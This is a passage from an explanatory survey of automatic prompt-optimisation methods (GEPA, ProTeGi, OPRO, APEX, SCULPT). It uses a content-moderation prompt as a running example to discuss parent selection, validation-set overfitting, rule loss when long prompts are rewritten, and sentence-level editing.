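GEPA's way of choosing the parent in step 1 relies on the idea of a Pareto front. One prompt dominates another if it does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. In the definition that *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026) gives, the front consists of all the prompts that no other prompt dominates. Take three versions of the moderation prompt and three comments, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

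| Prompt | Slur quoted in a complaint | Veiled threat | Insult in a short story | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

P has the best average, so a greedy search would edit only P. But Q is the only prompt that handles fiction, so no other prompt dominates it. R has the same average as Q, but P dominates R because it handles every example that R does, plus the threat. The front is therefore P and Q. GEPA picks parents from the front at random, in proportion to the number of examples on which they have the top score, so it would edit P two thirds of the time and Q one third. R stays in the pool but can't become a parent, as *AdaGEPA* (2026) explains.

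Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *optimize_anything*, a later paper from the same project, that an average hides what a prompt is good at. If Q's rule about fiction came from a good critique, discarding Q because of its average would lose that rule. A child of Q can keep the rule while further edits improve how it handles the other comments.

GEPA's rule is slightly narrower than the definition of the front, because a parent must also have the top score on at least one example. The two agree when answers are either right or wrong, but can differ when scores are graded. Suppose there are two examples, and one prompt scores 0.6 on both, a second scores 1 and 0, and a third scores 0 and 1. The first prompt has the best average and neither of the others dominates it, but GEPA would never choose it as a parent, though it could still return it at the end.

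A prompt can also be on the Pareto front because it got lucky on one example. It is chosen as a parent less often than a prompt that leads on many examples, but it still uses some of the budget.

Agrawal and colleagues compared three rules for choosing which prompt GEPA edits next, keeping the rest of the method fixed. On four tasks with the Qwen3 8B model, the starting prompts scored 48.8 on average. Always editing the best prompt (greedy search) raised this average by 6.1 points, a beam search of width 4 raised it by 5.1, and the Pareto rule raised it by 12.4. The Pareto rule had the highest score on all four tasks. Greedy search scored slightly higher than beam search, the reverse of ProTeGi's result, so it is unclear whether keeping several prompts helps if the search ranks them only by their average scores.

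### New candidates or better tests of old ones

GEPA uses most of its budget on validation. Agrawal and colleagues report that it needed only 79 to 737 runs on training examples to reach the best prompt, depending on the task, out of total budgets of several thousand runs. Most calls to the target model therefore scored existing prompts and produced no new ones.

In *Explore More, Validate Less*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) moved some of the effort from validating candidates to generating them. Their method builds a pool of 100 prompts. To revise a prompt (the parent), the program tests it on 15 training questions and forms five groups of three answers, each group containing at least one error. The optimiser model writes one revision per group, and the revision joins the pool if it beats its parent on those three questions. It can then become a parent without further testing. Once the pool is complete,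 the program scores 20 of the 100 prompts on the full validation set, which usually has 300 examples, and returns the one with the highest score.

Testing a revision on three questions is a very weak check. If every answer were a coin toss, a revision no better than its parent would pass about 39 per cent of the time, partly because each group of three must include a question that the parent got wrong. Zhou and Cheng's method, choosing its 20 prompts at random, still scored higher than GEPA, which had 30 full validations. With Qwen3.5-9B, the average score over five benchmarks was 41.4 for the starting prompt, 43.0 for GEPA and 45.2 for Zhou and Cheng's method. With Llama-3.1-8B, the three averages were 19.4, 21.3 and 22.0.

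Zhou and Cheng also tried a small neural network that predicts which prompts are worth validating. It beat random choice in five of ten comparisons and lost in the other five, so the benefit seems to come from the larger pool, not from predicting which prompts to validate. But the comparison with GEPA doesn't prove that, because they did not match the total budgets and their method generated many more prompts.

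Hu and Tang found a similar trade-off in GEPA when they changed the size of its validation set. With the same number of evaluations, GEPA produced a pool of 91 prompts using 16 validation examples, but only 9 using 256. On question classification, the final prompts scored 18.5 and 19.0 points higher than the starting prompt on fresh examples, so many roughly tested candidates did about as well as a few carefully tested ones. MIPRO benefited more from a larger validation set, which left its set of proposed instructions largely the same. Its gain on fresh examples rose from 5.8 to 11.4 points. Careful testing therefore helps when it doesn't reduce the number of new candidates.

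### Why the winner looks better than it is

A small validation set may be good enough for finding a prompt, but the winning score says much less about how good that prompt is. If a prompt's true accuracy is $p$, its measured accuracy on $n$ random examples has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is the typical size of its deviation from $p$. For $p = 0.5$ and $n = 150$ it is 4.1 points. Halving it takes four times as many examples.

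Choosing the highest score favours lucky prompts, and the error grows with the number of candidates. If all the candidates have a true accuracy of 50 per cent and their errors are independent, the best score on 150 examples will on average be about as follows:

| Number of candidates | Highest measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 54% |
| 16 | 57% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 384 | 62% |

The last row uses the number of candidates that Kumar and colleagues allowed each method in their moderation experiments. A search could appear to gain 12 points without any real improvement in the prompt. This false gain is usually smaller in practice, because the candidates are tested on the same examples and share much of their text, so their scores tend to rise and fall together.

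Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, estimated how much of the best prompt's gain comes from chance. They collected 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments, including final prompts from ProTeGi and GEPA, and measured each one's accuracy on the identity group for which it did worst. The best prompt gained 1.9 points over the starting prompt. They then redrew the test examples 4,000 times and subtracted each prompt's observed gain, so that no prompt was truly better than the start. The best of the 36 still gained 2.7 points on average, so chance could explain the 1.9-point gain. On another task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, the best prompt was a real improvement. It gained 3.8 points, and chance accounted for only 1.4 of them, even though it was picked from 33 prompts.

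Prompt optimisers overestimate their gains much more when the validation set is tiny. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 validation examples, GEPA measured a gain of 38.8 points on question classification, but the gain on 600 fresh examples was 19.2. On sorting bank customers' queries, the measured gain was 18.8 points and the gain on fresh examples was 1.2. With 256 validation examples, the two gains differed by at most 3 points.

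A prompt that is already good leaves less room for real improvement, but chance can inflate the measured gain just as much. When Hu and Tang started GEPA from its own best earlier prompts, again with 16 validation examples, the reported gains were 25 points on both tasks, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. Starting from a carefully written expert prompt carries much the same risk.

Scoring the winner on separate test examples avoids the problem. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, repeatedly split the separate examples in two, using one part to choose among the finalists and the other to score the chosen prompt. Hu and Tang tested only the starting and final prompts, on 64 unused examples. This removed the average bias, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. They calculate that confirming a gain of a few points would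 take a few hundred examples.

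## Why do short-prompt methods struggle with long prompts?

ProTeGi, OPRO and GEPA all have the optimiser model write a complete new prompt at every revision. This approach, called whole-prompt rewriting, causes little trouble when the prompt is a single question, but Hsieh and colleagues consider it "extremely difficult" to rewrite a long prompt in one request.

### Forty rules at once

The moderation prompt has about forty rules, counting each definition, condition, exception and worked example as one. An optimiser model that rewrites the whole prompt to change one rule also has to reproduce the other 39. If it keeps each rule intact 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, there is a 68 per cent chance that all 39 stay intact through one rewrite, and about a 10 per cent chance that they do through six. In a prompt with three rules, the two unchanged ones would have an 89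 per cent chance of staying intact through six rewrites.

The selection step won't reliably catch a lost rule. If the exception for fiction matters for only one comment in a hundred, a validation set of 122 comments has a 29 per cent chance of containing no such comment. Hsieh and colleagues found that scores on their small training sets sometimes failed to reveal a harmful edit.

The faulty rule is also harder to find in a long prompt. If the target model labels the neighbour's complaint "Moderate Harm", the cause could be the definition of a slur, the condition for Moderate Harm, the wording of the exception for reported abuse, or a misleading worked example. ProTeGi's template prompts the optimiser model for reasons why "the prompt" failed, but not for where in the prompt the fault is. If the optimiser model misidentifies the cause, it may rewrite a rule that was working.

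An experiment by Kumar and colleagues gives some idea of how hard this is. They damaged their 1,335-word misinformation prompt on purpose and had OPRO and ProTeGi improve it, with GPT-4o as the target model:

| Version of the prompt | Score before optimisation | After OPRO | After ProTeGi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of instructions and examples swapped | 26.5 | 43.0 | 37.8 |
| Spelling and grammar corrupted throughout | 1.5 | 45.8 | 48.5 |

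The undamaged prompt scored 51.5. Corrupting the language lowered the score far more than swapping the blocks, yet both methods repaired the corrupted language better than the swapped blocks. Bad spelling is obvious in every line, but the optimiser model can notice a misplaced block only by working out which instruction belongs where. These results come from only one prompt, though, and on a task about judging causes, swapping the blocks barely lowered the score.

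An edit that fixes one error can contradict another rule. Suppose the target model misses some veiled threats, and the optimiser model adds that any mention of violence is at least Moderate Harm. The new rule catches the threats but clashes with the exceptions for fiction and reported abuse. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, found a real case. Their question-answering prompt required a single JSON object (a machine-readable format) "and nothing else". They optimised it with GEPA, MIPRO and TextGrad, another method based on critiques. On HotPotQA, the new prompts got the target model to reason before answering, which made it more accurate but broke the JSON rule. Replies were limited to 200 tokens, so between 14 and 47 per cent of them, depending on the optimiser, ended before giving an answer. That prompt had only a handful of rules,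 whereas a prompt with forty rules has 780 pairs that could conflict.

The number of possible edits grows even faster. If each of the forty rules had just one alternative wording, there would be over a trillion versions of the prompt. Testing each version also costs more, because every call to the target model includes the whole prompt. Kumar and colleagues report that ProTeGi cost $8.30 to run on a 367-word prompt and $18.30 on the 1,335-word one.

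Caching reduces the cost of long prompts, because a provider can store its processing of a prompt and charge less when the same text is sent again. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced ACE, reports that caching cut the input cost of a finished prompt by 83 per cent with GPT-5.1. The saving is smaller during a search, since every new candidate is a new text.

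Recent models seem to have less trouble reading a long prompt than rewriting one. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested reading by padding the prompts for a set of visual puzzles with other puzzles, which increased their average length from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2 to 42.0 per cent and GPT-5.4's from 28.2 to 24.6, but neither drop was statistically significant. However, a model can ignore irrelevant puzzles, whereas any of the forty rules might apply to the next comment.

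### Context collapse

The most dramatic recorded loss comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an LLM agent writes code to carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as email and a file system. Zhang and colleagues ran an agent with Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method that keeps a document of useful strategies and code and includes it in the prompt. After every task, an LLM rewrites the whole document. At one of these rewrites, nearly everything disappeared:

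| Document | Length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.7% |
| After step 60 | 18,282 | 66.7% |
| After step 61 | 122 | 57.1% |

Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025), which introduced the method, describes one possible cause. Instead of copying the old document, the model sometimes wrote a placeholder such as "Previous content [...] preserved". If the program saves that reply as the new document, the previous content is lost. The paper also notes that LLMs struggle to write long, well-organised texts.

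This is a single case, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often such collapses happen. Over the whole benchmark, the agent averaged 51.9 with Dynamic Cheatsheet and 42.4 without it, so the collapses must have been rare or the method must have recovered from them. It's also unclear why a 122-token document should be worse than none. Losing the document explains a fall to about 63.7, but the rest of the drop could be due to chance or to the remaining text being misleading.

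ProTeGi and GEPA are less likely to suffer a collapse this large because they test a new prompt before building on it, which Dynamic Cheatsheet does not do. Gradual losses are harder to catch. *AnalogAgent* (2026), a paper on designing electronic circuits with LLMs, describes a prompt that shrank from 4,100 to 1,400 tokens over 30 rewrites. The first version included detailed evidence from a circuit simulator about why a design had failed. By the tenth rewrite, much of this evidence had become general guidance, and by the thirtieth, the details needed to fix the circuit were gone.

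### Brevity bias and its opposite

Zhang and colleagues also describe a "brevity bias", a tendency of optimisers to end up with short, generic prompts. In the moderation prompt, this would mean replacing the 200 words of exceptions with something like "Consider the context of the comment."

The evidence they cite for this is weak. It comes from *The Prompt Alchemist* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used OPRO to improve prompts for writing unit tests, short programs that check whether other code works. OPRO's prompts were nearly identical. Many began "Create unit tests to", and the tests they produced repeated the errors of earlier ones. But the starting prompts were single sentences too, so the experiment could not test whether OPRO removes detail from long prompts. It shows only that OPRO failed to add what was missing. The shrinking circuit prompt is better evidence, although it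 is also a single case.

Several other studies found that prompts grow during optimisation. Liu and colleagues say GEPA suffers from "prompt bloat" because it keeps adding redundant or contradictory rules. Across seven benchmarks, its prompts grew from an average of 214 characters to 1,878. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method with shorter prompts, and they deliberately chose weak starting prompts, which had to grow to become useful. But Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also saw growth with their own method, RPT, whose prompts kept getting longer after the scores had levelled off. *SAGE* instructs its optimiser model both to keep all existing rules and to avoid bloat. On a task of labelling financial terms, the prompt still reached about 12,000 tokens and did poorly on test examples, while on AppWorld it stayed at about 1,500.

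GEPA has been criticised for both faults. Zhang and colleagues use it as their example of an optimiser that favours short prompts. Its prompts are less than about a third as long as MIPRO's, but Agrawal and colleagues point out that most of the text in MIPRO's prompts is worked examples, whereas GEPA's are mostly instructions.

A short prompt tends to grow when a model rewrites it, because it contains little to remove and each error suggests something to add. A prompt that is already long can shrink. There is therefore no good evidence that models generally favour shorter prompts. Length is also a poor guide to how much of the original content remains, because a rewrite can add 50 words about threats while dropping the exception for fiction.

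### Three short-prompt methods on longer prompts

Kumar and colleagues compared APE, OPRO and ProTeGi on ten tasks while developing SCULPT, their own method for long prompts. Four were the moderation tasks with expert-written prompts, four were reasoning tasks, and the other two required the model to choose from 28 emotions or 14 kinds of harm. GPT-4o wrote the prompts and served as the target model. Each method could produce up to 384 candidates. APE generated them directly, OPRO wrote one per step, and ProTeGi wrote 64 in each of six rounds. The reported scores are averages for the best four prompts over three runs.

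Kumar and colleagues give the average length of the starting prompts as 1,000 words, but the lengths they list average about 870, and six of the ten prompts have fewer than 510 words. It is therefore worth separating the moderation tasks from the rest:

| Tasks | Words in starting prompt | Starting score | APE | OPRO | ProTeGi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 279–2,644 | 54.9 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 56.1 |
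| Four moderation tasks | 933–2,644 | 52.8 | 36.2 | 50.9 | 54.5 |
| Six other tasks | 279–509 | 56.2 | 53.1 | 57.7 | 57.1 |

APE did badly on the moderation tasks because it never uses the experts' prompt, and the few examples it works from can't convey 1,500 words of policy. On hate speech it scored 29.3, compared with 46.8 for the starting prompt. The gap shows how much the experts' text helped, but it doesn't test how well a method can rewrite that text.

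OPRO and ProTeGi started from the existing prompt but barely improved it on average. Most of ProTeGi's gain came from the emotion task, where the score rose from 7.8 to 17.8. Its average gain on the other nine tasks was 0.2 points. On three tasks with short prompts, OPRO gained 13 points on average and ProTeGi 15. This difference is the best evidence in the comparison that these methods work less well on longer prompts, but the short-prompt tasks were different and may have had more room for improvement. Nearly all of the gain on the short-prompt tasks came from counting objects and finding the odd one out. On the third task, classifying sentiment, neither method gained as much as two points.

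ProTeGi's worst result was on formal fallacies, the task of telling valid arguments from invalid ones, where the score fell from 80.2 to 70.1. GPT-4o rated how much each optimised prompt differed from the original, and the formal fallacies prompt scored close to 0.9, among the highest. Kumar and colleagues conclude that excessive changes can distort the task. However, ProTeGi changed the 2,644-word prompt for inappropriate content about as much, and the score there fell by less than two points.

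A small validation set could also explain the fall on formal fallacies. The task had only 24 validation examples, so the measured accuracy of a prompt with a true accuracy of 80 per cent would typically be off by about 8 points. With so many candidates, ProTeGi could easily have selected a worse prompt by chance. The starting prompt was only 382 words long, so this result is weak evidence about prompts of a thousand words or more.

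The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older methods. Kumar and colleagues stopped SCULPT after 8 steps, where its performance peaked, because further steps led to overfitting. But they ran ProTeGi for all six rounds, although its developers had found that its test scores peaked at around three.

The results also depend on the target model. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, OPRO raised the average score on four of the tasks from 47.5 to 51.7. On the self-harm task, which has a 933-word prompt, the score rose from 34.9 to 51.8. A short-prompt method can improve a long prompt a great deal, perhaps mainly when the target model follows the original prompt poorly.

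### Do newer models still lose content?

GPT-4o is long out of date, and it was especially bad at preserving text. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields. Each edit came with a second edit that reversed it. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger into one file per category and then merge the files back together. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference is an error the model introduced.

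After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, GPT-4o's documents scored 14.7 out of 100 for similarity to the originals. GPT 5.4 scored 71.5, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.9. After two edits, GPT-4o scored 45.6 and GPT 5.4 scored 94.3. If Kumar and colleagues repeated their comparison with a newer model, whole-prompt rewriting would probably do less damage.

The damage still grows with the length of the document. For GPT 5.4, Laban and colleagues measured these scores:

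| Document length | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| 2,000 tokens | 98.4 | 89.9 |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.1 | 79.0 |
| 8,000 tokens | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |

The moderation prompt would come between the first two rows, so it might lose about a tenth of its content over 20 edits. Most of that loss would probably happen in a few edits, rather than gradually as the calculation with independent slips assumed. About 80 per cent of the damage came from a few round trips that each lost 10 points or more, while others left the document almost perfect.

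The kind of damage has also changed, with weaker models mostly deleting content and the strongest mostly altering it. In a moderation prompt, a missing exception is fairly easy to spot, but a reviewer could easily overlook a change from "any slur" to "repeated slurs".

These figures probably overstate the danger for prompts. Most prompt revisions are smaller than splitting a ledger and merging it again, and Laban and colleagues found that reorganising a whole document was harder than making local changes. Several irrelevant documents in the models' context also made their results worse.

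Models seem particularly likely to drop secondary requirements when they shorten a text. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) studied how LLMs condense a coding agent's history when it gets too long. On real coding sessions, none of the systems tested kept more than 28.6 per cent of the users' side constraints. The systems kept constraints more often if the user had repeated them, worded them strictly or put them near the end. An optimiser model isn't trying to shorten the prompt, so it should lose less, but the exceptions in a moderation prompt are similar to these side constraints.

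Han and Kim got a much better result with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rewrote whole prompts for all three of their optimisers. They checked 63 times whether a requirement's key phrase was still in the optimised prompt, and it was missing only twice. But their starting prompts had just three or four such requirements, and searching for a phrase can't detect a new sentence that contradicts the requirement.

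## Can a long prompt be improved one sentence at a time?

If an optimiser changes one sentence of the moderation prompt and a program copies the rest, the other rules can't get lost. Hsieh and colleagues took this approach in 2023, in what they believe was the first study of optimising whole long prompts. Kumar and colleagues call this method APEX, but *APEX* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method with the same name.

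The 2023 method searches using only scores and a record of earlier edits. It uses no critiques and never gives the optimiser model a wrong answer or an explanation of one.

### One step of the search

APEX starts from a prompt that a person has written and splits it into sentences. It keeps a pool of up to four prompts and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool at random.
2. Pick one of its sentences.
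3. Have the optimiser model rephrase that sentence. The basic instruction is "Generate a variation of the following instruction while keeping the semantic meaning."
4. Put the new sentence in place of the old one and score the resulting prompt on the whole training set.
5. Keep the four best prompts, counting the new one.

Hsieh and colleagues tested a beam search that updates its pool of prompts after every new candidate. They compared it with a genetic algorithm, which combines parts of good prompts and changes them at random. Their genetic algorithm produced eight candidates before each update, so 50 evaluations allowed only about six updates.

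Each rewrite had to keep the original meaning because this lets people check that the final prompt still describes the intended task, and because a narrower search is less likely to overfit when there are only about a hundred training examples.

### Learning from earlier edits

Random rewording wastes many evaluations, so APEX records the sentence before and after each edit, along with the change in score.

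First, it gives the optimiser model earlier edits as examples. Suppose the score rose when "So, it is true that Lesley is a great-grandfather of Leroy" became "Therefore Leslie is Leroy's great-grandfather". The program includes this pair when the model has to rephrase another sentence that begins "So, it is true that", and the model may shorten that sentence in the same way. If an edit lowered the score, the program reverses the pair, with the worse sentence as the original and the better one as the rewrite.

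The program shows at most four earlier edits, all to sentences similar to the current one. It measures similarity with an encoder, a model that turns each sentence into a vector so that similar sentences get similar vectors.

Some of these examples will be misleading. If a rewording has no real benefit but happens to change whether six of 125 training answers are correct, the score will typically rise or fall by about two points. APEX would still record the edit as a success or a failure.

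The second use of the record is to choose which sentence to change. This is a bandit problem, with sentences as the slot machines. But a prompt can have 37 sentences, and with 50 evaluations each would get only one or two tries. APEX therefore uses a linear bandit called Lin-UCB, which applies what it learns from one sentence to similar ones. Let $\phi(s)$ be the encoder's vector for sentence $s$. The program first calculates

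$$w = (H^{\top}H + \lambda I)^{-1}H^{\top}r$$

- $H$ has one row for each earlier edit, containing the vector of the sentence before the edit.
- $r$ lists the changes in score that followed.
- $w$ is a list of weights for predicting the change in score from a sentence's vector.
- $\lambda I$, a number times the identity matrix, pulls the weights towards zero, so that a few lucky edits don't lead to large predictions.

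The program then picks the sentence $s_i$ with the highest value of

$$\phi(s_i)^{\top}w + \alpha\sqrt{\phi(s_i)^{\top}A^{-1}\phi(s_i)}, \qquad A = H^{\top}H + \lambda I$$

The first term is the predicted gain from changing the sentence. The second measures uncertainty and is largest for sentences unlike any the search has already changed. The constant $\alpha$, which Hsieh and colleagues set to 0.05, sets the weight of the second term.

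In an invented example, each sentence's vector has two numbers and $\lambda = 1$. The search has made two edits, both to sentences with the vector (1, 0), and they raised accuracy by 0.02 and 0.04.

| Candidate sentence | Vector | Predicted gain | Uncertainty term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as those edited | (1, 0) | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.049 |
| Unlike those edited | (0, 1) | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
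| Partly similar | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.016 | 0.038 | 0.054 |

The program would change the partly similar sentence, which has a fairly high predicted gain and a fair amount of uncertainty. The prediction in the first row is 0.02, below the average gain of 0.03, because it is pulled towards zero.

Hsieh and colleagues did not fully trust these predictions, so half of the time APEX ignores the formula and picks a sentence at random. The formula only predicts where rewording is likely to raise the score, based on where rewording has raised it before, so it can't identify a faulty sentence.

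### Results on Big-Bench Hard

Hsieh and colleagues tested APEX on eight tasks from Big-Bench Hard, a collection of problems on which earlier language models had not beaten the average person. The prompts were 435 to 745 words long and contained a task description and several worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. Each task had 125 training and 125 test examples. The target model was Google's text-bison, and PaLM 2-L rephrased the sentences. Every method could evaluate 50 prompts on the training set, which required 6,250 answers from the target model.

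The table gives test accuracy, averaged over three runs. "Phrase only" means that OPRO tuned only the phrase "Let's think step by step", which appears in the worked examples.

| Task | Words in prompt | Original prompt | Phrase only | Greedy search | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal judgement | 678 | 58.9 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 63.7 |
| Translation errors | 745 | 54.4 | 55.7 | 53.6 | 58.7 |
| Ambiguous pronouns | 671 | 58.0 | 61.8 | 63.4 | 68.0 |
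| Formal fallacies | 741 | 60.0 | 62.4 | 68.8 | 73.1 |
| Adjective order | 539 | 74.4 | 79.6 | 79.3 | 85.5 |
| Closing brackets | 679 | 16.0 | 20.4 | 17.3 | 20.9 |
| Coloured objects | 435 | 82.0 | 81.5 | 81.1 | 83.5 |
| Logical deduction | 461 | 38.8 | 50.3 | 51.3 | 54.7 |
| Average | 619 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 63.5 |

The genetic algorithm averaged 57.6. APEX beat greedy search on all eight tasks, so even with only 125 test examples per task, its lead is unlikely to be due to luck alone. Its 8.2-point gain over the original prompt is slightly less certain, because the original scores seem to cover all 250 examples, not just the test half. APEX's average training accuracy was 65.6, about two points above its test accuracy, which suggests mild overfitting.

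Much of APEX's largest gain, 15.9 points on logical deduction, may come from a single phrase. Tuning "Let's think step by step" alone gained 11.5 points on the same task. One of the prompts that APEX found for this task replaces that phrase with "Let's think things through one step at a time". The other changes look just as trivial, such as replacing "Eli finished last" with "Eli came in last place".

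To find out what the two uses of the record contributed, Hsieh and colleagues removed one at a time on four tasks. Their test scores, with greedy search for comparison, were:

| Method | Pronouns | Fallacies | Adjectives | Deduction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete APEX | 68.0 | 73.1 | 85.5 | 54.7 | 70.3 |
| Without earlier edits as examples | 66.9 | 66.1 | 78.1 | 53.2 | 66.1 |
| Without the bandit | 63.1 | 72.8 | 80.3 | 50.4 | 66.7 |
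| Greedy search | 63.4 | 68.8 | 79.3 | 51.3 | 65.7 |

Removing either one lowered APEX's score by about four points, leaving it at most a point above greedy search. It's unclear why each would help so little without the other. These are also the four tasks on which APEX gained the most, so the record may matter less on the others.

### A rewrite that reversed the logic

Instructing a model to keep a sentence's meaning doesn't guarantee that it will, and Hsieh and colleagues found a case where PaLM 2-L did not. In the prompt for formal fallacies, one sentence in a worked example began "Whoever is not a great-grandfather of Clyde is a stepbrother of Brian". PaLM 2-L reversed the implication, writing that anyone who is a stepbrother of Brian is not a great-grandfather of Clyde.

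In the rewrite, "if not A, then B" became "if B, then not A", where A means being Clyde's great-grandfather and B means being Brian's stepbrother. The original excludes anyone who is neither, while the rewrite excludes only people who are both.

The worked example depends on the original version. Its argument is that Dana's ancestors are not great-grandfathers of Clyde, that everyone who is not a great-grandfather of Clyde is a stepbrother of Brian, and that Dana's ancestors are therefore stepbrothers of Brian. With the second step reversed, the conclusion no longer follows, but the example still presents the argument as valid, so it now contains the mistake that the target model is supposed to detect. The rule still appears correctly later in the example, so the prompt also contradicts itself.

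This edit raised training accuracy and lowered test accuracy. APEX accepted the edit because it chooses prompts by training score and has no separate validation set or check on meaning. Hsieh and colleagues don't give scores for the edit alone. For the finished prompt, they report 92.1 per cent on training examples, 83.1 on test examples and 76 on both together. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because the combined accuracy can't be lower than both the training and test accuracies. If the test figure is right, the prompt was still much better than the original, which scored 60.

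A score may be a poor test of whether a worked example is logically sound. Earlier researchers found that examples with invalid reasoning helped models almost as much as valid ones, and *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* reports a similar result on Big-Bench Hard.

The same slip in a moderation prompt could turn "If a comment attacks only an idea, it is not hate speech" into "If a comment is not hate speech, it attacks only an idea." The second sentence is false, since a birthday greeting isn't hate speech and attacks nothing. But a reviewer could easily miss the error because the two sentences use nearly the same words.

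### Why APEX did not help with GPT-4o

In Kumar and colleagues' comparison of ten tasks with GPT-4o, APEX's prompts averaged 53.5, while the starting prompts averaged 54.9. Almost all of the drop came from the ambiguous pronouns task, where the score fell from 74.1 to 61.5. On each of the other nine tasks, the score changed by at most 1.4 points. Kumar and colleagues don't explain the fall on ambiguous pronouns, and APEX had gained ten points on the same task in its original test, with a different prompt and target model. The search ran for 384 steps, so it had ample opportunity to find better prompts.

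Kumar and colleagues conclude that APEX "struggles with complex, instruction-heavy prompts". One likely reason is that rephrasing can't add a missing rule. If a new coded slur comes into use after the experts have written their definitions, rewording the existing sentences won't explain it to the target model, and adding an explanation would break the instruction to keep the meaning. The Big-Bench Hard prompts may have suited APEX better because their worked examples already showed how to solve the problems, so clearer wording could be enough.

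The results on the task of choosing from 28 emotions fit this explanation. APEX raised the score only from 7.8 to 8.0, whereas ProTeGi more than doubled it. ProTeGi can add text, and when Kumar and colleagues had an LLM classify its edits, about 70 per cent added a section or an example. But being able to add rules doesn't guarantee an improvement, since ProTeGi gained almost nothing on average across the other nine tasks.

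Another possible reason is that GPT-4o is less sensitive to wording than text-bison. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that recent models were more robust than researchers had believed. Much of the apparent sensitivity came from scoring methods that marked correct answers wrong because of their phrasing. Some of APEX's original gains could also have come from scoring, if the new wording led text-bison to phrase its answers in a way the scoring program recognised.

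Wording still affects how well some models perform. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, an older model. In *Brittlebench* (2026), paraphrases by an LLM did less harm than other small changes to a prompt, and occasionally improved the scores of open-weight models.

When Kumar and colleagues used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, APEX raised the self-harm score by 4.7 points and lowered the misinformation score by 7.3, so rewording clearly affected this model. But the average over four tasks barely changed, from 47.5 to 47.3. GPT-4o's results may have changed so little because it is less sensitive to rewording, but that can't explain why APEX failed to help Llama.

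### Edits that do more than rephrase

Hsieh and colleagues acknowledged changing one sentence at a time as a limitation, and suggested changing several sentences together or merging them. Later methods allow more kinds of edit. For example, the method in *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025) can insert, delete, reorder and summarise parts of a prompt.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Prompt itself*, also changed the method for choosing which part to edit. Their program hides one segment of the prompt at a time and measures how this affects the examples that the target model got wrong. A bandit algorithm then chooses a segment and a type of edit, such as an insertion. The method had the best score in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, but that comparison doesn't show how much the insertions contributed.

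Three of the four researchers who developed the 2023 method went on to use critiques in the 2026 version of APEX. In Wang and colleagues' method, the optimiser model criticises five errors and revises the prompt, without having to keep its meaning. The method now uses the search history to help choose the errors, with preference for examples that recent prompts got right only some of the time. On a test of following precise instructions, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 38.5 per cent with the starting prompt to 52.3 per cent. When the errors came only from examples that all the recent prompts had failed, accuracy fell to 30.3 per cent.

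## How can a critique be tied to one part of a long prompt?

SCULPT, which Kumar and colleagues designed for long prompts, combines critiques with local edits. It gives every part of the prompt an address, and each critique must list the addresses of the parts it identifies as faulty. ProTeGi's critiques can point out a missing rule, but they attribute errors to the prompt as a whole. Rephrasing one sentence at a time leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged but can't add a missing rule.

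### Turning the prompt into a tree

SCULPT first converts the prompt into a tree, in which headings contain subheadings and instructions, and instructions can contain examples. Each of these parts is a node. In the moderation prompt, the exception for reported abuse would be a node under the heading "Exceptions", and its text would have the address "Exceptions > Reported abuse > body". The exception's examples would have a separate address.

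GPT-4o does the conversion, with instructions to arrange the text under headings and bullet points without changing, adding or deleting anything. This is itself a rewrite of the whole prompt, so it could lose or alter a rule, but it happens only once rather than at every revision. Kumar and colleagues don't describe any check that the conversion preserves the content.

### Two kinds of critique

The optimiser model then plays two roles, a critic that writes critiques and an actor that chooses edits. The critic starts with structural feedback, which Kumar and colleagues call the preliminary assessment. The critic reads the prompt without seeing any of the target model's answers and looks for mistakes, unsuitable examples, missing information, unclear or repetitive wording, bad grammar and excessive length.

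The critic gives error feedback after the target model has answered some training examples. For each wrong answer, the critic explains what probably led the target model to that answer, searches the prompt for instructions that could have caused the error, suggests changes, and lists the addresses of the nodes at fault.

These addresses are guesses. The actor's instructions say that the addresses "can be incorrect sometimes" and that the actor should correct them, whereas ProTeGi's edit template presents each critique as a fact. But the actor receives only the nodes the critic named and the headings above them, so if the fault is in another node, the actor may not have the text it needs to detect the mistake.

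### From critiques to candidate prompts

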